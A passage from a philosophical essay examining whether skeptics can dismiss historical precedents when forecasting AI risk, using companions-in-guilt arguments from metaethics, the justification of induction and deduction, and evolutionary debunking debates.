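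To see why, imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability but never reports a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times over. Suppose the true probabilities of the events she forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and call her lowest figure ε. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, her average is worse than a perfect forecaster's by roughly ε². Random variation in the average of N forecasts is about √(0.1/N). To detect the difference, we need the variation to be much smaller than ε², so N must be much larger than

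0.1/ε⁴.

With ε at 0.01, that is 10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. The same difficulty affects forecasts of any risk that small, whether or not it involves AI.

A good theory can also support a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is such a theory for asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Scientists can use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. So Narayanan and Kapoor trust a calculation about a climate with no analogue in recorded history. They distinguish this case from AI because an asteroid impact is purely physical, whereas the main unknowns about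 AI concern technological progress and governance.

That is a stopping rule, and it isn't special pleading. It also covers projections of a climate warmer than any people have lived through, at least when scientists calculate the effect of a given amount of carbon dioxide without predicting how much people will emit. But it doesn't make every physical prediction precise. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists nuclear winter among the effects that scientists don't yet understand well or find hard to quantify.

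Whether a nuclear war begins, however, depends on what leaders want, fear and believe about each other. The National Academies' committee found little direct evidence from which to estimate its probability. In a reply included in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the nuclear expert Peter Scoblic calls nuclear war close to "a definitional example" of Knightian uncertainty, or uncertainty without statistics from past experience. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace publicly doubted estimates of the probability of nuclear use. He later compared the task to forecasting a modern US presidential election from the results before 1804, though he thought it was still worth trying. Forecasts of nuclear risk can also use the same method as forecasts of AI risk. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute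 asked its 169 forecasters about nuclear catastrophe and extinction as well as AI.

There is still a difference. Scoblic says that forecasting nuclear war becomes easier if we break the question into pieces, and he expects conventional fighting to come first. We can then write

P(nuclear war) ≈ P(conventional war) × P(nuclear use given conventional war).

Conventional wars have a long history, and researchers can study past crises even for the second factor. People can also divide the question about AI into steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as test scores and economic effects. But the last step, from a superintelligence to human extinction, has no comparable record. The parity between the two estimates is therefore strong but incomplete.

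Giving up estimates of the risk of nuclear war would have some drawbacks. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), fear of Russian nuclear use was one reason the United States hesitated to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that nothing was more serious than even a rise in the possibility of nuclear use from 5% to 15%. But his point depends more on the increase and the stakes than on either figure. The National Academies committee called the policy relevance of an overall risk estimate "unclear", but recommended risk analysis for narrower questions, such as how often to inspect a nuclear facility.

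Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore give up the overall figure and continue to worry about nuclear war. They could even more easily give up estimates of extinction through nuclear war, the closest companion of all, because one can think a nuclear war is worth preventing without believing it would cause extinction. In a discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, one commenter considers a published estimate too high and would judge many measures against nuclear war mainly by their ordinary costs and benefits.

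A reader of AI as Normal Technology found a companion that would be more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor to abandon, which is their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The reader pointed out that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If we know too little to say how large the risk is, we may also know too little to say which policies raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because comparing risks can be easier than estimating their size. An engineer can know that a second lock makes a door safer without knowing how often burglars try it. But they still need a reason to think that restrictions raise the risk. Any reason they give will be about how people and AI systems are likely to behave, and they say nobody has a reliable theory of that.

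### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

Tyler Cowen objected more broadly to predictions of AI catastrophe in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term results of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He still concluded that "we should take the plunge".

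Cowen relies on precedents twice. He cites printing and fossil fuels as evidence that forecasts of radical technologies fail, so he does infer something about AI from past cases. He also cites printing and fire as evidence that going ahead turns out well, since few people would undo printing even though it contributed to terrible wars. The first inference is consistent with agnosticism about where AI will lead. But the second conflicts with it, as does his expectation that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is as much a medium-term forecast as a prediction of extinction is.

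Cowen also argues that the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, so avoiding change is not an option, and the United States may as well get some benefit from the upheaval. This argument needs only shorter-term predictions, which he thinks people can make, though imperfectly. But it doesn't show that going faster is better than going slower.

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. The charge is slightly unfair to Cowen, who expected a great deal of disruption and had funded some work on making AI safe. Alexander then looked for better versions of the argument and tested each on a companion case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

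The fact that no major invention has killed everyone so far may not be a good reason to assume that AI won't. No alien starship has killed anyone either, and few of us would find that reassuring. Alexander adds that someone could pick a different base rate. By his count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, and the predecessors died out every time.

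We can't show that extinction is unlikely by pointing out that it is only one of many possible outcomes, because the probability we get depends on how we list them. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If we list 99 harmless possibilities and one in which they kill everyone, and treat all of them as equally likely, the risk is 1%. But if we list 50 ways of killing everyone instead of one, the same method gives 50/149, or about 34%, even though nothing about the aliens has changed.

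Alexander also rejects the rule that we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it, and he uses a real case as the companion. He says that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors dismissed worries about human-to-human spread because nobody had yet produced evidence of it, but the virus did spread that way.

The two companions illustrate the trade-off. The starship resembles superintelligence because it may carry powerful minds with unknown aims, but it is imaginary, and in the story astronomers can already see it. The coronavirus was real, and ignoring it did terrible harm, but many viruses had spread between people before. Doctors could have used that record, whereas we have no similar record for superintelligence.

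Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI at 33%. He says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. This can't be right as a general rule, because if the aliens have come either to trade, to study us or to kill us, we can't give each possibility 50%. He is right that uncertainty doesn't make the risk small, but we can't infer the size of the risk from it either. A commenter on LessWrong's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* sensibly concluded that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

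### Disputes about the past

In *But AI is Different*, the pseudonymous AgentMa (2026) criticizes people who predict catastrophe from AI and reject the precedents against it. When told that societies have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, these people answer that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When told that a shortage of computing hardware limits AI's ability to improve itself, they answer that a smarter system would find a way around the shortage. AgentMa calls this reasoning "self-sealing" because people can always imagine a future system powerful enough to escape any comparison.

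AgentMa then argues that their reasoning proves too much. People still disagree about how much the internet contributed to economic output and about what ended slavery, although they have full archives. If we can't explain past events when we have so much information about them, we should be even worse at predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone.

This argument reverses the usual strategy. AgentMa infers from the companion's problems that the target must have worse ones. The parity premise becomes the claim that armchair prediction of AI is at least as hard as explaining history.

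That isn't generally true of prediction and explanation. A doctor can predict that heavy smokers are far more likely than other people to develop lung cancer, yet may be unable to say whether smoking caused a particular patient's tumor. To explain how much the internet added to the economy, an economist has to estimate what would have happened without it, but someone in 1995 didn't need that estimate to predict that billions of people would go online. People who disagree about how much each cause mattered can also agree on what many of the causes were.

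AgentMa has more direct evidence in a passage from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the Russian Revolution. Patel says the revolutionary factions argued intensely about the working class and the laws of history, but none of them anticipated what we now think matters for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange. He wonders whether people who debate AI are also asking the wrong questions. This example is closer to the AI case because the factions failed at prediction rather than explanation. However, it is only one case, and Patel chose it for its moral.

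If the argument worked, it would also count against the precedents AgentMa wants people to take seriously. We can't say whether humans will control AI as slaveholders controlled enslaved people unless we know why that control lasted and why it ended. But AgentMa gives what ended slavery as an example of a question that people can't settle.

In a reply, Vivek S accepts that the history of other technologies is a fairly good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But he finds it dubious to conclude that AI won't automate all human mental work just because electricity, television and the internet didn't. AI has a much clearer mechanism for automating that work than they did. Electric motors replaced muscle and television distributed programs, but neither could draft a contract or find a bug in software.

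His answer is partly empirical, since people can observe which tasks AI systems perform and check whether the list grows. If it stopped growing well short of human ability, the case for full automation would be weaker. So the charge of self-sealing doesn't apply to his answer, though it does apply to someone who says a sufficiently intelligent system would overcome any obstacle and won't say what evidence would count against this. The mechanism also bears only on the question about automation, not on how fast employers will change their working methods or whether people can control the systems. On the chance of humans losing control to AI, Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual argument, and he admits no approach is especially reliable.

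### Which companion for which skeptic

The comparison with induction in general is strongest against someone who rejects precedents just because AI is new. Skeptics with more specific objections can usually explain why those objections don't apply to predicting that the sun will rise. For them, the most effective comparison is often with an inference that supports their own view of AI.

For Barnett, the closer comparison is extrapolation from existing systems. He can give up the analogies to chimpanzees and golden retrievers, but without extrapolation he would have no reason to expect future AIs to be as manageable as the ones he describes. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war are a relevant comparison for Narayanan and Kapoor, but their own claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk is a stronger one, because their policy advice depends partly on it. Cowen could restore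 consistency by giving up his forecast that the good will outweigh the bad, but he would then have to defend going ahead with AI without it. AgentMa has to draw causal lessons from history to use the control of coerced populations as a precedent.

The strongest companions-in-guilt argument against people who call superintelligence different in kind rests on an inference they make themselves, from AI's record on particular tasks to what a far more capable system could do. Bensinger and colleagues made such an inference from AI's record in Go. They can still reject the history of electricity as a precedent for a specific reason, but they can't say that we can learn nothing about superintelligence from past cases.

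## The reply that ordinary induction has support AI analogies lack

People have some ground for trusting each of the companions discussed so far. A skeptic about AI precedents can ask what that ground is and whether AI precedents have it too. In 2014 Cowie turned this question into a general objection to companions-in-guilt arguments, probably the strongest so far. He concedes that epistemic facts exist and that they have every feature error theorists object to in moral facts. He still thinks the argument from epistemic facts to moral facts can't work.

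### Cowie's dilemma

Anyone who uses a companion needs an argument, which Cowie calls X, that the companion is in good standing. Cowie asks whether something like X also works for the target. If nothing like it does, the companion has support that the target lacks, so the two aren't on a par. Cowie calls this the objection from disparity. If something like X does work, we can use it to defend the target directly, and we don't need the companion. He calls this the objection from redundancy.

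Cuneo claims that epistemic nihilism defeats itself because it leaves nobody any reason to believe it. Cowie doubts that this proves nihilism false, but he grants it for the sake of argument and applies the same reasoning to morality. If there are no moral facts, nobody has a moral reason to keep promises. But people could still have excellent reasons to believe that there are no moral facts, because those would be reasons for belief. The self-defeat argument therefore supports reasons for belief but not moral reasons, which illustrates the disparity between them. On a stronger version of the argument, nihilism implies that no argument is valid. This version doesn't support moral reasons either, because a moral error theorist can still give valid arguments.

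Cowie argues that self-defeat would show that some categorical reasons exist despite being strange, without showing that they aren't strange. He compares this with a debate about numbers. Many philosophers would prefer not to believe in anything outside space and time, but W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should accept the mathematical objects that science can't do without. They didn't extend this to every abstract object, and they left out some exotic infinite sets that science has no use for. Cowie calls it "theft over honest toil" to accept those sets too because we accept numbers.

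A different defense of epistemic facts raises the problem of redundancy. Nihilism about these facts implies that no belief is better justified than any other, which seems plainly false. The moral error theory similarly implies that there is nothing wrong with torturing babies for fun, which also seems plainly false. But anyone persuaded by the torture example already has sufficient reason to reject the moral error theory and doesn't need the comparison with beliefs. Cowie allows that the comparison gives such a person one more reason, but objects that it was meant to persuade people who didn't already agree.

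Cuneo anticipated something like the disparity objection. He answered that people who investigate anything with imperfect evidence need concepts such as negligence, dishonesty and closed-mindedness, which are partly moral, so if we can't do without investigation, we can't do without some moral facts either. Cowie doubts several steps of this argument, including the claim that investigators need these concepts rather than just find them useful. He also points out that if the argument works, it is a direct argument for moral facts that doesn't rely on the similarity between moral and epistemic facts.

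### What ordinary induction has going for it

Nobody seems to have used Cowie's dilemma against the parity argument for AI precedents, so this is a reconstruction. The companion is ordinary induction, such as expecting bread to nourish us, and the target is an analogy between some past case and advanced AI. People might trust ordinary induction because nobody can live without it, because denying it is self-defeating, or because it has worked.

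Someone who stopped expecting bread to nourish and floors to hold would not last long, while someone who stopped comparing AI with electricity would hardly notice. But this difference does not show that the AI comparison lacks support. We could also live comfortably without believing that the early universe was a dense fireball, or that an asteroid hit the earth at about the time the dinosaurs died out, yet both beliefs are well supported.

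A little logic shows what has happened to the skeptic's position. Let Nx mean that inference x concerns something unlike anything before it, and let Gx mean that x is in good standing. The skeptic who rejects AI precedents for novelty alone relies on

∀x (Nx → ¬Gx).

Tomorrow's bread is a counterexample, since it is new in some respect. The skeptic can answer that people can't live without inferences like that one. If Ix means that x is indispensable in this way, the principle becomes

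∀x ((Nx ∧ ¬Ix) → ¬Gx).

The fireball is still a counterexample, though bread no longer is, because there is only one universe and we can do without theories of its first second. The skeptic might next exempt inferences that rest on well-tested physics. That rule is respectable, and close to the one Philo used about the motion of the earth, but by then the skeptic has given up the claim that being new is enough to disqualify a precedent.

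The charge that denying induction is self-undermining is weaker than it sounds. Hume's argument doesn't rest on induction's past failures, which would make it inductive, and a person can follow it without making any prediction. An inductive skeptic who publishes the argument does seem to expect readers to go on using words as they did yesterday, but this shows only that the skeptic is behaving oddly. Even if the charge has some force against inductive skeptics, it has none against people who reject every comparison between AI and earlier technologies, because they can do so without relying on any such comparison. The two cases therefore differ here too.

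Most people would say they trust induction because it works. Whether AI analogies share this support depends on how we describe them. Inferring how AI will spread from how electricity spread is an inference from past to future, a kind that has succeeded countless times, though it has also often failed. It is also an inference from one general-purpose technology to another, and there have been only a few of those. If the AI greatly outperforms humans at everything, the inference also belongs to a type that nobody has yet been able to check. To say that AI analogies lack a good record, a skeptic has to choose one of these descriptions, and so choose a reference class of inferences. This is awkward for anyone who rejects AI precedents on the ground that no reference class is the correct one.

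Suppose everyone agreed to compare AI with general-purpose technologies, and the older ones had proved a good guide to the newer ones. Cowie's second objection would then apply. Anyone who wants to use electricity as a precedent should present that record, and an analogy with induction about bread would add nothing to it. Narayanan and Kapoor did something like this when they cited the small share of working hours that Americans spent using generative AI. That figure is direct evidence about how AI is spreading, and its weight doesn't depend on the problem of induction.

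### Whether success can support induction

Justifying induction by its past success is circular, as Hume pointed out. People sometimes conclude that induction is inferior to deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Haack (1976) argued in *The Justification of Deduction* that deduction has a parallel problem.

We can't justify deduction by experience, because experience could show at most that valid arguments usually lead from truths to truths, and they are supposed to do so always. That leaves justifying it by deduction. Varzi, in *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of the book in which Haack reprinted the paper, sets out how this goes for modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". The defense runs:

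1. Suppose that A and "if A then B" are both true.
2. By the definition of "if", when both of those are true, B is true.
3. So B is true.

Step 3 applies modus ponens to steps 1 and 2, so the defense uses the rule it defends.

Haack mainly objects that a bad rule can have such a defense too. She considers "modus morons", which infers A from B and "if A then B". For example, if it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it has rained. This inference is bad because something else, such as a street-cleaning truck, could have wet the street. But the rule still has a defense. Logicians count "if A then B" as true whenever B is true. Let Q be the statement "if B is true, then 'if A then B' is true".

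1. Suppose that B and "if A then B" are both true.
2. Then Q is true.
3. If A is true, Q is true.
4. So A is true.

Step 4 infers A from Q and "if A then Q", which is modus morons again. Objecting that step 4 is invalid would beg the question, because the dispute is about whether such steps are valid. The same problem arises for induction when a gambler expects his method to start working because it has always failed.

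The philosopher Michael Dummett thought that induction needs an argument that could persuade a doubter, while deduction needs only an explanation of why it works, which can be circular. According to Varzi, Haack replied in 1982 that already believing in deduction doesn't justify it, because then any universally accepted belief would be justified. She also argued that if a circular explanation were enough, modus morons would have one too.

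Haack's paper supplies a companions-in-guilt argument for induction. If the lack of a non-circular justification discredited induction, it would also discredit deduction, which hardly anyone will give up. Cowie would ask why we should accept deduction. One answer is that nobody can argue against modus ponens for long without using it, whereas Hume argued against induction without using induction. This difference is real, but it doesn't restore the demand for a non-circular justification, since deduction can't meet that demand either.

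There is a more constructive approach, on which a rule is justified as a means to something we want. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, argues that we can justify induction by deduction relative to one end, and deduction by induction relative to another. On this view, Huber says, someone with no cognitive ends at all needn't obey any logic. Huber praises the approach that Hans Reichenbach took in the 1930s. Suppose we want to know how often some outcome occurs in an endless series of cases. Induction tells us to estimate the frequency as m/n if the outcome occurred in m of the first n cases. If the frequency settles down to some limit p, then for any margin of error ε, however small, there is a number N such that

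|m/n − p| < ε for every n ≥ N.

Anyone who keeps using the rule will eventually get as close as they like to the true frequency, if there is one. This follows from the definition of a limit, so the justification is deductive.

The guarantee gives no upper bound on N and implies nothing about the next case. It also holds for rules that nobody would want. A forecaster who answers "90%" for the first million cases, whatever happens, and m/n after that will reach the same limit. So Reichenbach's justification has some of the trouble that Haack found in circular justifications.

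It doesn't give skeptics about AI the contrast they need either. Advanced AI will presumably arrive only once, so there is no long run in which errors about it could even out. But a particular bridge is also built only once, and engineers still learn from earlier bridges.

None of these attempts shows that success supports induction as a whole. But for people who already trust induction, a record of success can show that one type of inference is better than another, which is how doctors learned to trust human trials more than studies of mice. Everyone in the AI dispute trusts induction to that extent, so a skeptic can fairly say that predictions about bread have a better record than predictions about superintelligence. Both kinds of prediction are inductive, however, so the comparison gives no reason to treat analogies about AI as something other than induction.

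### Whether inductive support is one relation

Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, tried to defend the original argument against Cowie by claiming that reasons for belief and moral reasons are the same relation between different things. Dinosaur bones are a reason to believe that dinosaurs existed. The fact that a woman will die without your help is a reason to help her. If these were two unrelated relations, "reason" would be ambiguous the way "bank" is. But we can say in one sentence that the fact that a woman is drowning is a reason to believe she is in danger and to jump in, which suggests that "reason" has the same meaning in both cases.

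If moral reasons and reasons for belief involve the same relation, and reasons for belief exist, then accepting moral reasons adds more instances of something we already believe in rather than a new kind of thing. The only remaining objection from strangeness is that we should believe in as few instances as possible. Cosker-Rowland considers this a weak preference, easily outweighed by the reasons against declaring all our moral judgments mistaken.

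Cosker-Rowland gives the example of a parent who comes home from an island in the South Pacific and asks a very young daughter about it. The daughter correctly says that 246 people live there, that they got the internet on 3 December 2013 and that their favorite dish is passion fruit yoghurt. Suppose the parent knows there is no explanation for her correct answers. It would be unreasonable to stay confident that she will get the next question about the island wrong, even though nothing yet connects her to the answer. The parent should still be skeptical about faith healers and about strangers who claim to see the future.

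Cosker-Rowland also answers the comparison with mathematics. Defenders of the argument from science hold that only the things science needs exist, so it counts against an exotic set that science can do without it. But nobody holds that only the things we can't deny without defeating ourselves exist, so being deniable in this way doesn't count against moral reasons. Similarly, AI precedents lack some of the supports that ordinary induction has, but this would be an objection only if those supports were necessary. The fireball suggests that at least one of them, indispensability, is not necessary.

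The rest of Cosker-Rowland's reply applies to AI only if inductive support is also a single relation. In one sense it is. Cowie's *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), a second paper against companions in guilt, describes evidential support much as Lenman does, as one thing raising the probability of another given some background information. That description fits bread and electricity equally well. The encyclopedia entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* also counts most arguments from analogy as inductive in a broad sense and says their support varies in strength.

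But error theorists doubt that moral reasons exist at all, while hardly anyone in the AI dispute doubts that evidence exists. Skeptics instead doubt that the history of electric motors is evidence about advanced AI. Showing that bread and AI precedents would involve the same relation doesn't show that the relation holds in both cases, just as the fact that Jane Austen was Cassandra's sister doesn't show that she was anyone else's.

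Whether an induction holds depends heavily on background information. A chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample of alcohol can expect other samples to boil at the same temperature under the same pressure, but a teacher who measures one pupil can't expect the rest of the class to be the same height, because of what we know about alcohol and children. Some philosophers conclude that induction has no general form. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* takes a more moderate view. It gives analogies a general form that includes a background hypothesis linking two sets of properties, and it ties confidence in the conclusion to confidence in that hypothesis.

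For electricity, the hypothesis might be that general-purpose technologies spread slowly because firms have to reorganize to benefit from them. The fact that bread has always nourished us does not support this hypothesis. A historian of factories might be able to support it, but that support would be direct evidence for the precedent, as Cowie argues in the objection from redundancy.

The island example has the same limit. Predicting how a language model's successor will behave is perhaps like asking the daughter another question about the island, while predicting superintelligence from electric motors may be more like trusting a fortune-teller because she once got the island right. People who disagree about AI precedents disagree about which of these their case resembles, and the example can't settle that. The example also takes induction for granted, since the parent reasons from the daughter's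 past answers to her next one, but that doesn't matter in an argument with someone who already trusts induction.

Cowie's second paper includes another dilemma, which is harder to apply to AI. If reasons for belief are just evidence, as Lenman suggests, the parity between moral and epistemic reasons fails. If they aren't, the error theorist can accept that there is evidence but deny that there are reasons for belief, as Fletcher's nihilist does. She can agree that the departure board makes it likely that her train leaves at 8:25 while denying that she has any categorical reason to believe it.

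Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, finds this last position absurd. If Abe sees a tiger's paw print in the forest and says, "I have evidence that there is a tiger nearby, but no reason to believe it," Campbell thinks the remark is as absurd as "It is raining, but I don't believe it", the kind of remark the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Cowie's error theorist would say that Abe has a reason only if he cares about having true beliefs.

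Whoever is right about Abe, a thoroughgoing skeptic about AI precedents can't use this escape, because the skeptic denies that past cases are any evidence about AI. The error theorist gives up only categorical reasons and wants to keep evidence.

### What the comparison can still do

According to Cowie and Rowland's introduction, the philosopher Louise Hanson (not the economist Robin Hanson) answers Cowie by distinguishing metaphysical from dialectical companions-in-guilt arguments. On one way of drawing the distinction, a metaphysical argument uses the comparison to support a claim about the target, for example that moral facts are no stranger than facts we already accept, while a dialectical argument uses it only to show that a particular argument against the target doesn't work.

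Hanson's own example is about taking people's word for things. It seems fine to believe that today is Monday because someone says so, but odd to accept on the same basis that murder is wrong. Some philosophers explain the difference by appealing to expressivism, the view that moral judgments are attitudes other than beliefs. Hanson replies that it is just as odd to accept expressivism because someone says so. If oddness were a sign that a judgment isn't a belief, then accepting expressivism wouldn't be a belief either.

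Elson, reviewing the collection *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, isn't sure it is so odd. He says he might well have accepted expressivism on someone's word as a first-year graduate student. He also suspects that expressivists could welcome the wider conclusion as a victory. These doubts concern companionship and costliness in this one example, and they don't undermine Hanson's distinction.

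On the dialectical reading, Cowie's dilemma is a much weaker objection to the parity argument for AI precedents. If the skeptic rejects the precedents because AI is new, bread is a counterexample, whatever makes bread trustworthy. A skeptic who replies that bread has special support gives up the original principle for a narrower one, and now has to say what that support is and why a precedent needs it.

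The objection from redundancy is also weaker, because showing that an argument is bad is different from showing that its conclusion is false. Someone who knows nothing about the history of factories can see that novelty alone is a poor reason to ignore that history. In the same collection, *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, Lillehammer makes a related point about the charge that these arguments are unsound or redundant. People who "fall short of philosophical omniscience" can learn something from finding that a troublesome feature occurs elsewhere. If the feature causes trouble in one place but not another, comparing the two can also help us find out why.

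A pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms will say that 3/7 + 2/5 is 5/12. His teacher can ask him to try ½ + ½ the same way. He gets 2/4, which is a half, and sees that the method is wrong. The test works even though ½ + ½ is a much easier sum and he has other ways of knowing the answer. But he still doesn't know what 3/7 + 2/5 is, and he can't find out by trying more easy examples.

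The parity argument does the same when someone dismisses the history of electricity because AI is unlike anything before it. It shows that this reason is bad, but it doesn't make electricity good evidence about AI. That would require showing that what slowed the spread of electric motors will also slow the spread of AI, and the reliability of bread is irrelevant to that.

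## Evidence that an inference fails, as opposed to lack of proof that it works

A skeptic who accepts that novelty is a bad reason to dismiss AI precedents may have a better one, which is that forecasts based on such precedents tend to go wrong. This objection is easy to confuse with the complaint that nobody has shown such forecasts to be reliable. But demanding proof of reliability would call nearly all our beliefs into question, whereas evidence of error can count against one kind of belief without affecting the rest. This difference could serve as a stopping rule for skepticism. Philosophers have examined it closely in a dispute about evolution and morality.

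### Vavova on debunking

Evolutionary debunking arguments try to undermine moral beliefs by explaining how people came to hold them. Parents who felt obliged to look after their children left more descendants, so natural selection would have favored the feeling whether or not the obligation was real. Darwin thought that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The philosopher Sharon Street and others aim the argument at moral realism, here the view that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to such facts, a match between the two would be a striking coincidence.

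Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), argues that debunkers often rely on a principle that is far too strong. She sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. Evolution has influenced our moral beliefs.
2. So we have no good reason to think that those beliefs are true.
3. If you have no good reason to think that a belief is true, you can't rationally keep it.
4. So we can't rationally keep our moral beliefs.

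A "good reason" here has to be independent of the beliefs in question. Otherwise we could answer, as Derek Parfit did, that pain really is bad and evolution led us to believe it. Street calls this kind of answer question-begging.

But step 3 then applies to much more than morality. We can check our eyes against our ears, but we can't check all our senses together without using at least one of them. So we have no independent reason to think perception is reliable, and step 3 would require us to give up everything we have learned through it, including the theory of evolution. Step 1 is also unnecessary, because the senses fail this test however they arose.

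Vavova thinks debunkers should replace steps 2 and 3 with these:

- This influence gives us good reason to think that our moral beliefs are mistaken.
- If you have good reason to think that a belief is mistaken, you can't rationally keep it.

Under the original step 3, we should doubt a belief until someone shows that it is trustworthy. Under its replacement, the debunker has to produce evidence of error, and that evidence may concern only a few beliefs. Vavova's example is a study of job applications in which identical CVs did better under stereotypically white names than under stereotypically black ones. A manager who prefers Emily's CV to Lakisha's should doubt her ranking when she hears about the study, because she thinks names are irrelevant to the job. The study gives her no reason to doubt her eyesight or her arithmetic.

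A debunking argument that targets too many beliefs undermines the ones it relies on. Street extends her argument to beliefs about reasons for belief, such as the belief that because every tiger so far has eaten meat, we have reason to expect the next one to. Vavova replies that if we can't trust our beliefs about what is a reason for what, we can't trust the debunker's reason either. She suggests a rule of thumb, the "inverse rule of debunking", that the more such an argument targets, the weaker it is likely to be. Disagreement works similarly. If a friend who shares most of your moral views disagrees with you about abortion, you may have made a mistake, but you learn very little from the disagreement of a psychopath who rejects all your moral views.

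Vavova doubts that evolution gives us evidence that our moral beliefs as a whole are mistaken, because the debunker would have to show that true moral beliefs differ from those that helped us survive. For example, suspicion of people who look different may have helped our ancestors survive, and we think racism is wrong. But this shows a difference only if we rely on our belief that racism is wrong. A debunker who has set aside all moral beliefs can't use that one, and for all they know, morality could be about anything, including survival.

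### Koon's defense of the debunkers

Koon (2021) defends the debunkers in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*. Koon agrees that demanding independent proof would lead to general skepticism, and instead uses a weaker principle, that we lose our justification for a set of beliefs if the balance of independent evidence suggests that their source is unreliable.

In one of Koon's examples, a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee. The drug makes half the people who take it see imaginary geese. On his way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He shouldn't reason that the geese are real and so the drug hasn't affected him. He has independent evidence that his goose sightings are unreliable, and he can't use those sightings to rebut it. Nobody has similar evidence against the senses in general, so Koon's principle gives no reason to distrust them.

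To answer Vavova, Koon needs a case in which someone finds evidence of error without knowing anything about the subject. A physicist gives Pete a black box that clicks and tells him it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. Pete calls the manufacturer and learns that the box is a metronome, discarded because it couldn't keep time. He should stop trusting it as a detector, although he still doesn't know what morphic resonance fields are or whether they exist.

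Koon explains this by noting that things suited to one job fail at most others. The heart pumps blood well, but it can't do arithmetic or keep off the rain. If our moral sense evolved to help people cooperate, it probably doesn't also detect moral facts independent of us.

The metronome is a good example, but Pete knows more than he seems to. He knows nothing about the fields, but he does know something about instruments, and he trusted this one only because the physicist told him to. Once he stops believing the physicist, he has no reason to trust it. People trust their moral sense without anyone recommending it, so it is less clear what reason for trust they lose when they learn how it evolved.

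In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova argues that nobody can learn from a completely neutral position on a subject that they are probably mistaken about it. In her view, we can't tell that evolution has misled us unless we may rely on some moral beliefs when we judge the debunker's case, and if we may, we can use those beliefs to correct the others.

Koon and Vavova both reject the demand for independent proof, and both take induction for granted. Koon acknowledges that the argument about hearts and metronomes relies on past experience with organs and tools. A skeptic who denied that we can learn from past experience therefore couldn't use the argument.

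### Two complaints about AI forecasts

"Nothing shows that precedents carry over to AI" is a demand for proof. If the proof can't rest on past cases, then the inference from electricity to AI fails, but so does the inference that bread will nourish us, as Hume pointed out. Someone who says "Forecasts of this kind have often been wrong" is instead claiming evidence of error, which need not count against other kinds of forecast. Astronomers' forecasts of eclipses have an excellent record, so failed forecasts of flying cars are no reason to doubt them.

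The complaint about errors itself relies on induction, so an inductive skeptic who makes it uses the kind of reasoning they reject, as does a debunker who attacks all reasons for belief and then offers one.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives examples of people who have also tried to debunk beliefs about AI by explaining where they come from. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton attributed his own worry about existential risk to being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen called pessimists "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". By Vavova's standard, Hinton's mood counts against his view only if we have reason to think that mildly depressed people judge technology less accurately than cheerful people do. Without such evidence, we could just as easily dismiss the optimists for being cheerful. Andreessen's charge of self-interest has the same problem,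 since investors in AI also profit if people believe them.

We can often check forecasts, unlike moral beliefs. If somebody predicts that AI will pass a certain test by a certain year, we can wait and see whether it does, so we don't have to decide between Vavova and Koon.

Nobody has been able to check a forecast about superintelligence, so a skeptic could use Koon's metronome example to argue that people learned to forecast by thinking about cars and telephones, and that tools rarely work outside their purpose. But Koon's point is about a task chosen at random. A kitchen knife is useless for most tasks, but it will probably open a parcel, because that also takes cutting. The skeptic would still have to say how forecasting superintelligence differs from forecasting telephones, and the argument is only as strong as that difference.

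To show that a type of forecast is worthless, a critic needs to show that it does no better than guessing, not just that it often fails. Suppose a dispute can end in three equally likely ways, and a forecaster is right 46% of the time. She is wrong more often than not, but guessing would be right only 33% of the time, so her forecasts are worth having.

### Experiments on analogies

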